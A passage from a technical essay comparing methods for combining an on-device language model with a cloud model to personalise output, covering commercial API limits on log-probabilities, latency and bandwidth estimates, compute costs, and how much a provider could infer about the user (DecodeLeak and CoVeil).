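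*CoSteer* compares methods by whether they need training or extra modules. By that measure, CoSteer is easier to adopt than proxy-tuning, which requires a fine-tuned small model. But both methods need the same access to the cloud model, which may be the harder requirement to meet.

### Commercial interfaces in late 2026

As of 9 November 2026, OpenAI's chat interface lets a caller request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. If the model writes a token outside the top 20, the interface reports −9999 instead of the token's actual log-probability. A caller can also request up to 128 answers at once and pays for the tokens in all of them. These options are enough for best-of-n and UserAlign. Twenty probabilities per position would also be enough for PAD, but not for ARGS.

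A list of the 20 most likely tokens usually covers most of the probability but often omits personal details. Without the user's history, the cloud model would seldom rank the restaurant name "Gino's" in its top 20. The list would then give the device only an upper limit on the name's probability, which is the probability of the last token listed. In the three-food example, a list of two would contain steak and salad. The device could still use the vegetarian's history to put salad first, with a probability of 0.77, but it could never choose tofu, the food whose probability her history raises most.

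OpenAI warns that the options differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the GPT-5 series returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. According to a comment in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on the forum, the restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

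GPT-5.1 may be an exception because callers can switch its reasoning off. If log-probabilities require reasoning to be off, OpenAI's strongest model returns none. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, from autumn 2026, reasoning is always on in that model and in GPT-6.1 Sol. According to the same guide, callers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They can also turn it off in GPT-5.6, released earlier in 2026. The reference page does not confirm which of these models return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

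A caller can influence which tokens the model writes without seeing their probabilities. An option called logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token, and the extreme values ban the token or force the model to write it. A phone could use this to keep "chicken" out of a recipe. But the caller sets the bias once per request, so the ban would also rule out a useful sentence such as "use squash instead of chicken". The provider would also see the list of banned words.

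OpenAI's reference lists no option for continuing a partial answer. The closest option is Predicted Outputs, where the caller sends text it expects in the answer, and the answer arrives faster if the model's own tokens match. Like the standard check in speculative decoding, this would remove personal details from the device's draft, and OpenAI also bills for the rejected tokens.

As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists no option for log-probabilities, logit bias or several answers per request. It does describe prefill, in which the caller ends the conversation with the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Anthropic recommended prefill to developers in 2025, though it did not work with extended thinking, the company's reasoning mode.

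Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's release note of 2 April. An error message of 20 June 2026, which a user posted in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, shows the same for that model. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model older than 4.6 that Anthropic does not mark as deprecated, and P³ could probably run on it directly. The newer models accept prefill in one case, when a caller resumes an answer that another model has refused to finish. The caller may supply only the text that the first model had already written, so a device cannot use this exception to insert its own words.

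The evidence on Google is older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error after requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around 2025. The request went through Google's interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support log-probabilities. Google's native interface may return more, and newer models may differ.

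When an interface cannot continue a partial answer, the device can paste the half-written text into a new request and ask the model to continue it. P³ and Stream Aligner need only text, so they could work approximately this way with any provider, though the model might restart the sentence or add an introduction. Methods that use probabilities have a further problem, because the new request changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities.

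### Why providers limit token probabilities

Complete sets of logits reveal part of the model that produced them. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, its hidden vector, by a fixed matrix $W$ that has one row per token:

$$z = W h$$

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the logits $z$ can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Anyone who collects slightly more than $d$ sets of logits can therefore work out $d$ and recover much of the information in $W$. Each token written with CoSteer supplies one set, so if $d$ is 4,096, 14 recipes of 300 tokens would be enough.

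Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such an attack works on commercial models. For less than 20 dollars, they extracted the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5-turbo. The interface returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, so they used logit bias to push other tokens into the list. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

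The attack recovers only one layer of the model. A competitor who wants a working copy can instead train a model on the closed model's outputs. Probabilities make that training more efficient because they show how the closed model ranks the alternatives to each token. Wang and colleagues describe SALT, a method in which even a compact model's probabilities sped up the training of a larger model. A frontier model's probabilities would presumably help much more.

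Cloud-side fusion would let a provider support personalisation without revealing the cloud model's probabilities, but the device would have to send its own probabilities to the cloud. SpecSteer is a partial compromise, but it still lets the device recover the cloud model's logits for 32 tokens after a rejection. The server sends 32 values with the small model's part removed, and the device has the same small model, so it can add that part back. By comparison, OpenAI's interface can return 20 log-probabilities.

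### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model may choose the dish during its hidden reasoning, before the device has any token to adjust. Better access to the visible answer would not solve this problem.

In the three-food example, the cloud model favours steak over tofu by 6 to 1. The vegetarian's history multiplies the odds of tofu over steak by 12.5, which is enough to put tofu ahead. If the hidden reasoning ended with a plan to grill a steak, and this raised the odds for steak to 990 to 1, the same adjustment would leave steak ahead by 79 to 1, and CoSteer's default strength of 1.78 would leave it ahead by 11 to 1. Stronger steering could force the word "tofu", but the model's input would still contain the plan for steak, and the cooking instructions might well follow that plan.

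To steer the cloud model's reasoning, the device would need the reasoning text and its token scores. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, but its documented log-probabilities cover only the visible message. The device model's signal may also become less useful, because it predicts from the request and the visible text without access to the reasoning that has already shaped the cloud model's answer.

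The experiments in *CoSteer* avoided this situation by running the Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off, so they do not show whether CoSteer can steer a model that reasons first. A user could switch reasoning off where the provider allows it, but the cloud model might then write a worse answer, and the reason for using it is that it writes better than the small on-device model.

Text instructions fit reasoning models much better, because the model reads an instruction such as "no meat" before it starts to plan. Asawa and colleagues trained advisors that improved GPT-5's answers without access to its token scores. Best-of-n still works, since the device judges only finished answers.

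### Models with different tokenizers

Combining token scores normally requires the two models to have the same vocabulary. Llama and Qwen models split text differently, so position 5,000 might stand for "tofu" in one model's list of scores and for a bracket in the other's. Adding the two lists would combine scores for unrelated tokens. A phone maker that wants one small on-device model to work with several providers would often face this problem.

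*CoSteer* describes two remedies for mismatched vocabularies. One is to combine scores only for tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Before generation starts, the software matches tokens by spelling and records each shared token's number in both vocabularies. At every step, it combines the two models' scores for the shared tokens, picks a token and gives each model its own number for it. The cloud model can then no longer write tokens that only it has. If "mushroom" is a single token only in the cloud model's vocabulary, the word has to be built from smaller tokens, to which the cloud model may assign a low probability.

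The other remedy combines the models one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text as a series of bytes, with one byte for each ordinary English letter. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each model, the software adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with each possible byte. The result has 257 entries, one for every byte value and one for an end-of-token symbol.
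2. It combines the cloud model's byte distribution with the device model's two distributions, with and without the personal context, and picks the next byte.
3. It keeps only the tokens that match the bytes so far and repeats the calculation for the next byte.
4. When it picks the end-of-token symbol, each model adds its own token for the finished string to its input, and the process starts again.

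Suppose that steak, salad and tofu are single tokens. Steak and salad both begin with "s", so the cloud model gives "s" a probability of 0.90 and "t" 0.10. The device model gives "s" a probability of 0.80 without the vegetarian's history and 0.50 with it. At CoSteer's default strength, the combined probability of "t", and therefore of tofu, is 0.57. Combining whole tokens gives tofu only 0.49. The byte method only approximates the token-level rule because it adds up the probabilities of tokens with the same beginning before it applies the adjustment.

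The paper's description of byte-level fusion suggests that the vocabularies need some overlap, although the paper presents the method as needing none. In step 4, both models must have a token for the same string. Tokenizers built from bytes normally include every single byte as a token, so generation can always continue, but possibly in very short pieces.

The researchers tested both remedies with Llama-3.1-8B as the cloud model and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the device model:

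| ROUGE-1 | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model with context | 39.75 | 23.08 | 22.89 |
| Cloud model without context | 39.33 | 34.58 | 26.93 |
| CoSteer, shared vocabulary | 41.82 | 33.72 | 25.01 |
| CoSteer, bytes | 42.84 | 33.58 | 23.29 |
| Cloud model with context | 43.91 | 36.39 | 30.54 |

Both remedies clearly helped on abstracts. On topic writing, both scored below the unsteered cloud model on all three overlap measures, with byte-level fusion 3.64 points lower on ROUGE-1. Results on reviews were mixed. Across all nine scores, the shared vocabulary beat the cloud model on five and byte-level fusion on four. The paper's conclusion that both enable effective collaboration is stronger than these results support.

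The different tokenizers are probably not the main cause of these losses. Steering the same cloud model with Llama 1B, which shares its tokenizer, also lowered ROUGE-1, to 31.68 on reviews and 26.11 on topic writing. With either remedy, the Qwen model scored higher than Llama 1B on reviews and lower on topic writing. The 1.72-point gap between the two remedies on topic writing is easier to attribute to the fusion method, since both used the same models.

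With a closed model, the limit on log-probabilities would also restrict byte-level fusion. OpenAI's interface supplies the bytes of each token it lists, so a device could do part of the calculation without the provider's tokenizer. But the totals in step 1 should include every token in the vocabulary, and the device would have log-probabilities for only 20.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published parameters) can read every logit, insert any token and display any reasoning the model writes. Most tests of token-level methods therefore use such models. In the table of methods compiled by Wang and colleagues, those that combine logits use Llama or Code Llama as the large model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear mainly in methods where the models exchange text or divide up requests. One exception is a 2024 system in which TinyLlama and GPT-3.5 collaborate at the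 token level.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For recipes and emails, that gap may matter less than having full access to the model. However, the estimate covers general capability, not personalised writing. The leading open-weight models are also generally far larger than the 8B and 32B models in these experiments, so running one still takes data-centre hardware.

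A company that hosts an open-weight model may return only text, which leaves users with the same limits as a closed model. They then need a host that exposes the model's scores or runs the software that combines the models' outputs, or they need to rent a server and install the model themselves.

Renting a server weakens the case for combining the models, because a user who trusts the server with her personal context can put it in the large model's prompt. In *CoSteer*'s tests on CoGenesis, the large model with context performed better than the steered one for all five pairs. Device-side fusion therefore suits the narrower case where the host will expose its model's scores but the user won't give the host her data.

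## Latency, bandwidth and compute cost

An answer that a phone and a server generate together may be too slow for the user, even with full access to an open-weight model. When the two devices share the work on every token, the delay depends on both models and on the network between them.

### A simple time model

Suppose the two models run at the same time for each token, and the phone and server then exchange one message in each direction. If the cloud model takes $T_c$, the device model $T_d$ and the round trip $R$, the time per token is

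$$t = \max(T_c, T_d) + R$$

*CoSteer* reports that each token takes about 40 milliseconds on the cloud model and 30 on the device model. If the two run in parallel and the network round trip is 50 milliseconds, each token takes 90 milliseconds and a 500-token answer takes 45 seconds, 25 of them spent on the network. The cloud model alone would need 20 seconds, because it doesn't have to wait for the device after each token. Doubling the speed of both models would only reduce the combined time to 35 seconds, because the network delay would stay the same.

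A user who reads the answer as it appears may not mind the delay. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *P/D-Device* that people read a few hundred words per minute, so each token can take hundreds of milliseconds. At 250 words per minute, a 500-token recipe takes about a minute and a half to read, twice as long as it takes to appear. The delay matters more when the user wants to send an email straight away, or when another program is waiting for the output.

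Network latency also varies. If one round trip in 20 takes 300 milliseconds instead of 50, an answer that needs 500 round trips takes about six seconds longer, and the text pauses 25 times.

### The size of the messages

For each token of an answer, CoSteer's server sends the phone a score for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen models have about 152,000 tokens, so at two bytes per score each message is about 0.3 megabytes. A 500-token answer needs about 150 megabytes, and 20 such answers a day would use about 3 gigabytes of mobile data.

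At 20 megabits per second, each set of scores takes 122 milliseconds to transfer, and together the transfers add a minute to the answer. *CoSteer* allows about 40 milliseconds per token for the network. Sending uncompressed scores in that time would require a connection of more than 60 megabits per second, even with no other delay.

Sending only the 100 highest scores would nearly eliminate this overhead. Each entry needs about six bytes, four for the token's number and two for its score, so a message shrinks to 600 bytes and the whole answer to 0.3 megabytes. As with the short lists that commercial interfaces return, the drawback is that a name such as "Gino's" may not be among the 100. SpecSteer sends even less, because the server returns only 32 scores, and only after a rejection.

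### CoSteer's pipeline and its faster variants

CoSteer saves some time by overlapping the two models' work:

1. The phone picks a token and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes the next scores and returns them, which takes about 80 milliseconds, half for the network and half for the cloud model.
3. Meanwhile, the phone runs its model with and without the personal context, which takes about 30 milliseconds.
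4. When the scores arrive, the phone combines them with its own in a loop of 20 iterations, which takes about 25 milliseconds.

The phone finishes step 3 before the server responds, so running the device model adds no delay. The remaining steps add up to 105 milliseconds per token, or 9.5 tokens per second. The researchers report 9.44, compared with 23.88 for ordinary generation.

*CoSteer* describes two faster variants. LightCoSteer, the one-iteration version, saves time in step 4. AdaCoSteer reduces network traffic by switching the steering off partway through. It watches the probability of the cloud model's favourite token, and once this has stayed above a threshold for several tokens in a row, the cloud model finishes the answer alone. The table gives the reported speeds, along with ROUGE-1 scores for the Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B pair:

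| | Tokens per second | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without context | 23.88 | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 |
| AdaCoSteer | 20.65 | 40.97 | 29.94 | 26.48 |
| LightCoSteer | 13.73 | 41.79 | 31.46 | 27.33 |
| CoSteer | 9.44 | 42.98 | 32.72 | 25.93 |

With its strength raised to 1.78, LightCoSteer would produce the same text as CoSteer 45 per cent faster, at about 13.7 tokens per second, so there is no need to choose between them. The network and the cloud model would then account for nearly all of the delay.

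AdaCoSteer keeps only about a third of CoSteer's improvement on abstracts, and on reviews it scores slightly below the cloud model alone. Its speed implies that it steers only about one token in ten. Like Nudging's threshold, its switching rule can fail when the cloud model is confident about something the user dislikes. Once the steering stops, it cannot affect anything near the end of the answer, such as how the user signs an email.

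### Speed and memory on real phones

The time model assumes that the phone has already loaded its model and read the personal context. Both steps can take several seconds. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, measured two small models while building a word game for Android. The measurements come from one developer and one phone, a Google Pixel 7 Pro with 12 gigabytes of memory, running the models on its main processor:

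| | Qwen3 0.6B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6B | about 2.6B |
| File size | 614 MB | 2,583 MB |
| Phone memory required | 2 GB | 8 GB |
| Time to load | about 5 s | about 10 s |
| Speed of reading a prompt | about 200 tokens/s | about 400 tokens/s |

Both models generated about 30 to 35 tokens per second, which fits CoSteer's figure of 30 milliseconds per token. Processing the personal context is the larger problem. Qwen3 0.6B takes about five seconds to process a 1,000-token context and another five to load, so the user could wait ten seconds for the first word. Keeping the model loaded would avoid half of this wait, but Jin and colleagues consider that unrealistic on phones because of the memory and power it would use.

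Longer contexts make the wait much longer. Jin and colleagues report that a device takes more than 10 seconds to produce its first token after an 8,000-token prompt, compared with less than one second in the cloud. At the speed Oliveira measured, Qwen3 0.6B would need 40 seconds. A phone could process a fixed profile in advance and store the result, but it could process texts retrieved for a particular request, such as the user's five most relevant reviews, only after the request arrived.

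P/D-Device hides this delay by having the cloud write the beginning of the answer. The cloud model reads the prompt and sends its first $L$ tokens. The phone displays them slowly while it reads the prompt itself, then takes over the writing. If the phone needs $T_{\text{read}}$ to read the prompt and the first cloud token arrives after $T_{\text{first}}$, the display time per token is

$$t_{\text{show}} = T_d + \frac{T_{\text{read}} - T_{\text{first}}}{L-1}$$

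If reading takes five seconds, the first token arrives after half a second and the cloud supplies 41 tokens, the text appears at about 143 milliseconds per token. This is still faster than most people read, and the user does not see the five-second wait.

The cloud also marks the most important sentences in the prompt, so the phone processes less text. In the experiments, the phone's average time to first token fell by 60 per cent. When the cloud model was larger than the phone's, the quality score was about 85 per cent of the cloud model's.

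The method does not carry over directly to private personalisation, because the cloud model must receive the same prompt as the phone, except for details such as names and phone numbers that the phone removes first. If the vegetarian keeps her history on the phone, the cloud model would write the opening without it and might well begin with roast chicken.

### The cost of running the device model twice

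CoSteer runs the device model twice for each token, but the two runs take less than twice as long as one if the phone processes both prompts as a batch. A language model spends much of its generation time moving parameters from memory to the processor, and a batch moves them only once for both prompts. Even if the phone ran the prompts one after the other at 35 tokens per second, they would take 57 milliseconds, less than the 90 milliseconds it waits for the server in the time model.

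Energy use is less certain, because a phone still uses power for work that causes no delay. As a rough illustration, a phone that draws 5 watts during a 45-second answer uses 0.06 watt-hours, or about 0.3 per cent of a 19 watt-hour battery. Fifty such answers a day would use about 16 per cent of the battery. Actual use depends on the phone and on which processor runs the model, and the operation counts in *CoSteer* do not measure it.

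### How much drafting helps

Suppose the phone drafts $K$ tokens at a time and the server accepts each with probability $a$. The average number of tokens that each round trip adds to the answer, including the replacement for a rejected one, is

$$E = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{K-1} = \frac{1-a^K}{1-a}$$

The time per round is $K T_d + R + T_c$, assuming the server can check a short block about as quickly as it can write one token. With blocks of five, a 50-millisecond round trip and 40 milliseconds for the cloud model, a 500-token answer takes:

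| Drafted tokens accepted | Phone's time per drafted token | Tokens per round trip | Round trips | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 ms | 3.36 | 149 | 36 s |
| 56% | 30 ms | 2.15 | 233 | 56 s |
| 80% | 8 ms | 3.36 | 149 | 19 s |
| 56% | 8 ms | 2.15 | 233 | 30 s |

In the first row, drafting cuts network time from 25 seconds to 7, but the whole answer takes only 9 seconds less than with per-token fusion because the phone spends 150 milliseconds writing each block while the server waits. In the second row, the server rejects so many drafts that the answer takes 11 seconds longer than with per-token fusion. Drafting therefore helps mainly when the phone is fast and the server accepts most of the drafted tokens.

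Jin and colleagues work through a similar example with a phone that drafts a token in 8 milliseconds. The server takes 30 milliseconds to check five tokens and accepts three on average. To keep to 35 milliseconds per accepted token, each round has to finish in 105 milliseconds. Drafting and checking take 70 of these, which leaves 35 for the network round trip. They consider this hard to achieve.

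### SpecSteer's 2.36-fold speedup

Lv and colleagues report that SpecSteer generated text 2.36 times as fast as Qwen3-32B running alone without personal context. These are the speeds behind that figure, with Qwen3-0.6B as the device model:

| | Tokens per second | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 22.58 | 1.00 |
| CoSteer | 9.71 | 0.43 |
| LightCoSteer | 16.03 | 0.71 |
| Standard speculative decoding | 22.13 | 0.98 |
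| SpecSteer, $\lambda = 1$ | 25.29 | 1.12 |
| SpecSteer, $\lambda = 0.5$ (default) | 39.29 | 1.74 |
| SpecSteer, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 53.29 | 2.36 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the server accepted about 80 per cent of the drafted tokens, compared with 29 to 40 per cent under standard speculative decoding, which gave no speedup.

The paper does not report the hardware, the network conditions or the number of tokens in each draft. The network was probably very fast or absent, because LightCoSteer needs a round trip for every token yet took only 18 milliseconds longer per token than the 32B model alone. A round trip of 40 or 50 milliseconds would have added more than that.

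The device model also seems to have run on something faster than Oliveira's phone. SpecSteer cannot produce text faster than its device model drafts it, since every token in the answer is either a drafted token or the replacement for one. Qwen3-0.6B writes about 35 tokens per second on the Pixel 7 Pro, well below SpecSteer's 53.29. A newer phone with a dedicated AI processor might be fast enough. But even if drafting took 8 milliseconds per token and 80 per cent of drafted tokens were accepted, the time model gives 19 seconds for a 500-token answer over a 50-millisecond connection, about the same as the cloud model alone. Network delay would cancel nearly all of the speedup.

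### Does keeping the context on the phone save computation?

CoSteer saves the cloud model the work of reading the personal context. *CoSteer* estimates the total number of operations on both machines, in trillions:

| Length of the personal context | Cloud model without context | Cloud model with context | CoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| 100 tokens | 0.87 | 1.74 | 1.35 |
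| 1,000 tokens | 0.87 | 9.98 | 2.98 |

With a 1,000-token context, the cloud model needs about 3.3 times as many operations as CoSteer. With a ten-token instruction such as "no meat, under thirty minutes", CoSteer needs more operations than the cloud model. The two need the same number at about 45 tokens. Minion's savings on long documents have a similar cause.

The factor of 3.3 applies to short answers. The figures in the table fit a request and answer of about 100 tokens in total. At the same cost per token, a total of 500 tokens would reduce the factor to about 1.7, because the answer itself would cost more under both options.

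With prompt caching, sending the user's profile to the cloud model could take less computation than CoSteer. A server can store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them in the next request. If the profile stays the same, the cloud model processes it once, and later requests need little more than the 0.87 trillion operations of a request without context. CoSteer would still need about 1.2 trillion even if the phone cached the profile too, because the device model runs twice for every token. Caching helps less when the context consists of texts retrieved for each request, as in the LongLaMP tests.

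Operation counts are also a poor guide to delay, because a server processes many prompt tokens at once but generates an answer one token at a time. The cloud model in Jin and colleagues' comparison responds to an 8,000-token prompt in less than a second, so a 1,000-token context might add only about an eighth of a second, while steering a 500-token answer adds 25 seconds in network time alone.

CoSteer has a stronger advantage in server memory, at least for long contexts. While the phone and server exchange messages, the server has to keep the intermediate results for the whole conversation, known as the KV cache. It can work on other users' requests in the meantime, but it cannot free this memory. One way to measure the cost is to multiply the number of tokens in the cache by the time they stay there. For a 100-token request and a 500-token answer, the cache holds 350 tokens on average:

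| | Average tokens in the cache | Time | Token-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without context | 350 | 20 s | 7,000 |
| CoSteer | 350 | 45 s | 15,750 |
| Cloud model with a 1,000-token context | 1,350 | 20 s | 27,000 |

By this measure, CoSteer more than doubles the memory use of an ordinary answer, but sending the context nearly quadruples it. The two options use the same amount of memory when the context is about 440 tokens long. Prompt caching does not remove the context's memory use, because the server must keep the cached results in memory while it generates the answer.

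Jin and colleagues found that a cloud model could handle 1.6 to 15 times as many requests when it wrote only the first 10 to 100 tokens of an answer instead of 200.

SpecSteer's compute estimate is harder to accept. Lv and colleagues report nearly 3.5 times fewer operations than the 32B model needs with a 10,000-token context. But in their table, lengthening the context from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the 32B model's compute by only 6 per cent, whereas in *CoSteer* the same change multiplies the cloud model's compute by more than five. The table seems to leave out most of the compute used to read the context. It also lists less compute for $\lambda = 0.75$ than for $\lambda = 0.5$, although the stricter check at 0.75 rejects more drafts and should therefore need more.

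Drafting normally saves time but not computation, because the cloud model has to process every drafted token, including those it rejects. With blocks of five tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, it processes about 1.5 tokens for each token in the answer. With a rate of 56 per cent, it processes about 2.3.

### Comparing the approaches

The next table applies the same assumptions to a 500-token answer with a 1,000-token personal context. The phone has already loaded its model, reads 200 tokens per second and writes a token in 30 milliseconds. The cloud model writes a token in 40 milliseconds, and a round trip takes 50. The times include the phone's five seconds of reading the context:

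| Approach | Round trips | Cloud model's work | Device model's work, besides reading the context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the context to the cloud | 1 | Reads 1,000 tokens, writes 500 | None | 20 s |
| Written instructions of 125 tokens | 1 | Writes 500 tokens | Writes 125 tokens | 29 s |
| Best-of-16 | 1 | Writes 8,000 tokens | Scores 8,000 tokens | 45 s |
| Fusion at every token, as in CoSteer | 500 | Writes 500 tokens | Runs twice for each of 500 tokens | 50 s |
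| Fusion for the first 32 tokens, then the device model alone | 32 | Computes scores for 32 tokens | Writes 500 tokens | 22 s |
| Device drafts blocks of 5, 80% accepted | 149 | Checks 744 tokens | Writes 744 tokens | 41 s |
| Cloud drafts blocks of 10, as in P³ | 74 | Writes 737 tokens | Checks 737 tokens | 42 s |

The calculation for P³ uses an acceptance rate of 91 per cent because the device model generated about 9 per cent of the tokens in Salemi and Zamani's tests.

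Best-of-16 needs only one round trip, but scoring the answers on the phone is slow. The server can write all 16 answers in parallel in 20 seconds, but a phone that reads 200 tokens per second needs 40 seconds to score them. The user also sees nothing until the phone has chosen an answer, whereas fusion and drafting show text as they produce it. A classifier as small as CLIPer's might score the answers much faster, and requesting four answers instead of 16 would cut the phone's scoring time to ten seconds.

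Sending written instructions is the fastest way to have the cloud model write the whole answer without giving it the full context. It also costs the provider little more than an ordinary request. A preference agent could be faster still, because it has learned the user's preferences in training and does not have to read the user's history each time.

Fusing only the first 32 tokens takes slightly longer than sending the context. In CoGenesis, it also kept most of the quality gain from fusing the whole answer. It needs only 1.6 seconds of network time, and the server can free its memory after about three seconds. But the small model then writes more than 90 per cent of the answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge even for later passages that need the larger model's, such as the cooking times at the end of a recipe.

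## What the cloud can learn about the user

Most of these methods accept slower answers to keep the personal context on the phone. A provider that never receives the user's profile may still be able to infer its contents, but papers often treat keeping the context on the phone as if it also kept her preferences secret. *CoSteer*, for example, claims a "strict privacy boundary" because the server receives only the chosen tokens. Wang and colleagues say that collaboration ensures privacy when the device model processes the sensitive data. Both claims concern what the phone sends, and neither shows how much the provider could infer.

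In the three-food example, the cloud model gives tofu a probability of 0.10, and the vegetarian's history raises it to 0.32. Suppose the provider believes that one user in ten has a history like hers and that everyone else gets the cloud model's own distribution. When her phone picks "tofu", the odds that she is one of these users rise by a factor of 3.2, which raises the probability from 10 to 26 per cent. After three separate dinner requests that all end in tofu, the probability is 78 per cent, even though her profile never left the phone.

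### What an honest-but-curious provider receives

Privacy research usually assumes an honest-but-curious provider, which runs the agreed software correctly but studies everything it receives to learn about the user. The provider has her request, its own model and every message from her phone. Yuan and colleagues call the full record of these messages the transcript, and they assume that the provider also knows the device model and how the two models' outputs are combined.

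A malicious provider could also send false probabilities. With device-side fusion, it could make "vegan" and "halal" equally likely at every position and watch which one the phone picks.

The transcript depends on how the models work together:

| Approach | What the server receives besides the request |
|---|---|
| Written rules | The rules |
| Local rewriting of a finished answer | Nothing |
| Best-of-n | Nothing, unless the conversation continues from the chosen answer, which reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits about the choice |
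| Cloud-side fusion | The device model's probabilities at every position, and the answer |
| Device-side fusion | The answer, one token at a time |
| Drafting on the device | Every drafted token, including the rejected ones, and the answer |
| Drafting in the cloud, as in P³ | The answer, and the places where the device overruled the draft |

In the last four approaches, the server has to receive the personalised answer because the cloud model continues from it. The server can also compare each token with the cloud model's own prediction to see where the user's preferences probably changed the text.

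### DecodeLeak: counting exposed words

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a provider could learn from token-level fusion in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*. Their DecodeLeak test uses two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. MedPriv comes from medical exam questions and CommPriv from questions about everyday stories. The cloud model receives the question and four possible answers. The device model also receives a private passage, which averages 48 words in MedPriv and 61 in CommPriv. For example, one medical question asks which drug would help "this man" live longer. His age, 70, and his severe heart failure are mentioned only in the private passage.

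GPT-5.4 selected questions that the private passage helps answer, then extracted the shortest phrases needed to find the right option. The researchers checked both steps by hand. They call these phrases "private evidence."

The main experiments paired Qwen2.5-72B in the cloud with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the device. The software averaged their probabilities, giving the device model a weight of 0.7. Together they answered 59.6 per cent of the medical questions correctly, compared with 44.5 per cent for the better of the two alone.

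The first stage of the test measures how many words of the private evidence appear among the likely tokens that the provider can list. At each position, the researchers took the $K$ most probable tokens. For cloud-side fusion, these came from the device model's uploaded probabilities. For device-side fusion, they came from the cloud model's own distribution, given the tokens the device had already chosen. They pooled the lists from the whole answer into one set $L_K$ and computed

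$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap L_K|}{|E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of tokens in the private evidence, without punctuation or common words such as "the".

In the second stage, the cloud model received the question and the lists for every position, and tried to reconstruct the private passage. The score is the share of the passage's words that appear in the reconstruction. The results for MedPriv with $K = 100$ were:

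| | Cloud-side fusion | Device-side fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Private-evidence tokens exposed, Qwen 72B and 1.5B | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Private-evidence tokens exposed, Llama 70B and 3B | 68.5% | 58.8% |
| Words of the passage recovered, Qwen | 41.1% | 39.2% |

On a sample of 200 questions, the Qwen models exposed about 60 per cent of the private-evidence tokens with cloud-side fusion and 50 per cent with device-side fusion.

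### How much would the provider have guessed anyway?

These percentages do not show how much the provider learned from the device, because the cloud model would have listed some of the same words from the question alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many. The private evidence for the man with heart failure includes "office", "treatment" and "failure", and a model answering a question about drugs would probably consider at least "treatment" without that evidence.

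The lists are also long, with a hundred tokens at each of up to 256 positions, or as many as 25,600 entries. Many are repeats, but the pooled set could still include much of ordinary medical vocabulary.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the baseline is substantial. In the strictest setting of its defence for device-side fusion, the pair answered only 20.2 per cent of the medical questions correctly, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The private passage therefore helped little, yet 25.6 per cent of the private-evidence tokens still appeared in the lists. That figure is only a rough guide, because the defence also made the model choose very unlikely tokens, which may have changed the lists.

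The reconstruction score may also overstate how much of the private passage leaks. Medical exam questions tend to follow a formula, such as "A 70-year-old man comes to the office because of", so an attacker could match many words by writing a typical case. A fair test would repeat both stages with a device model that has not seen the private passage and subtract the result from the original score.

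The results are also hard to apply to personal preferences. The researchers kept only questions whose answers depend on the private passage, so a correct answer often reveals something about it. If the models recommend a drug for heart failure, the provider can guess the diagnosis. The models also had to explain their answers, which makes them more likely to repeat facts from the passage.

A vegetarian diet works in much the same way, because it changes what the answer recommends. A preference for short emails without a greeting is different because the answer reveals the style but need not contain any facts from the old emails the phone learned it from. DecodeLeak would probably find fewer exposed words here. It would also miss the risk that a distinctive style, repeated in hundreds of emails, makes the writer recognisable.

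### CoVeil: sending fewer probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence, CoVeil, which runs on the device. At every step it minimises

$$J = -U + \lambda P$$

where $U$ measures how useful a message is for choosing the right token, $P$ measures how much it might reveal, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on privacy.

For cloud-side fusion, the message is a list of the device model's probabilities. Let $q_C(a)$ be the device model's probability for token $a$ with the personal context, $P_{\text{cloud}}(a)$ the cloud model's probability, and $a^*$ the token that ordinary fusion would choose. The utility is the average amount by which the uploaded probabilities increase $a^*$'s lead over $n$ candidate tokens. The privacy cost is the sum of $|q_C(a) - P_{\text{cloud}}(a)|$ over the uploaded tokens, since a large difference suggests that the personal context had an effect. With a weight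 of 0.7 on the device model, CoVeil uploads a token's probability only if

$$-0.7\,q_C(a)\left(\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]-\frac{1}{n}\right)+\lambda\,|q_C(a)-P_{\text{cloud}}(a)| < 0$$

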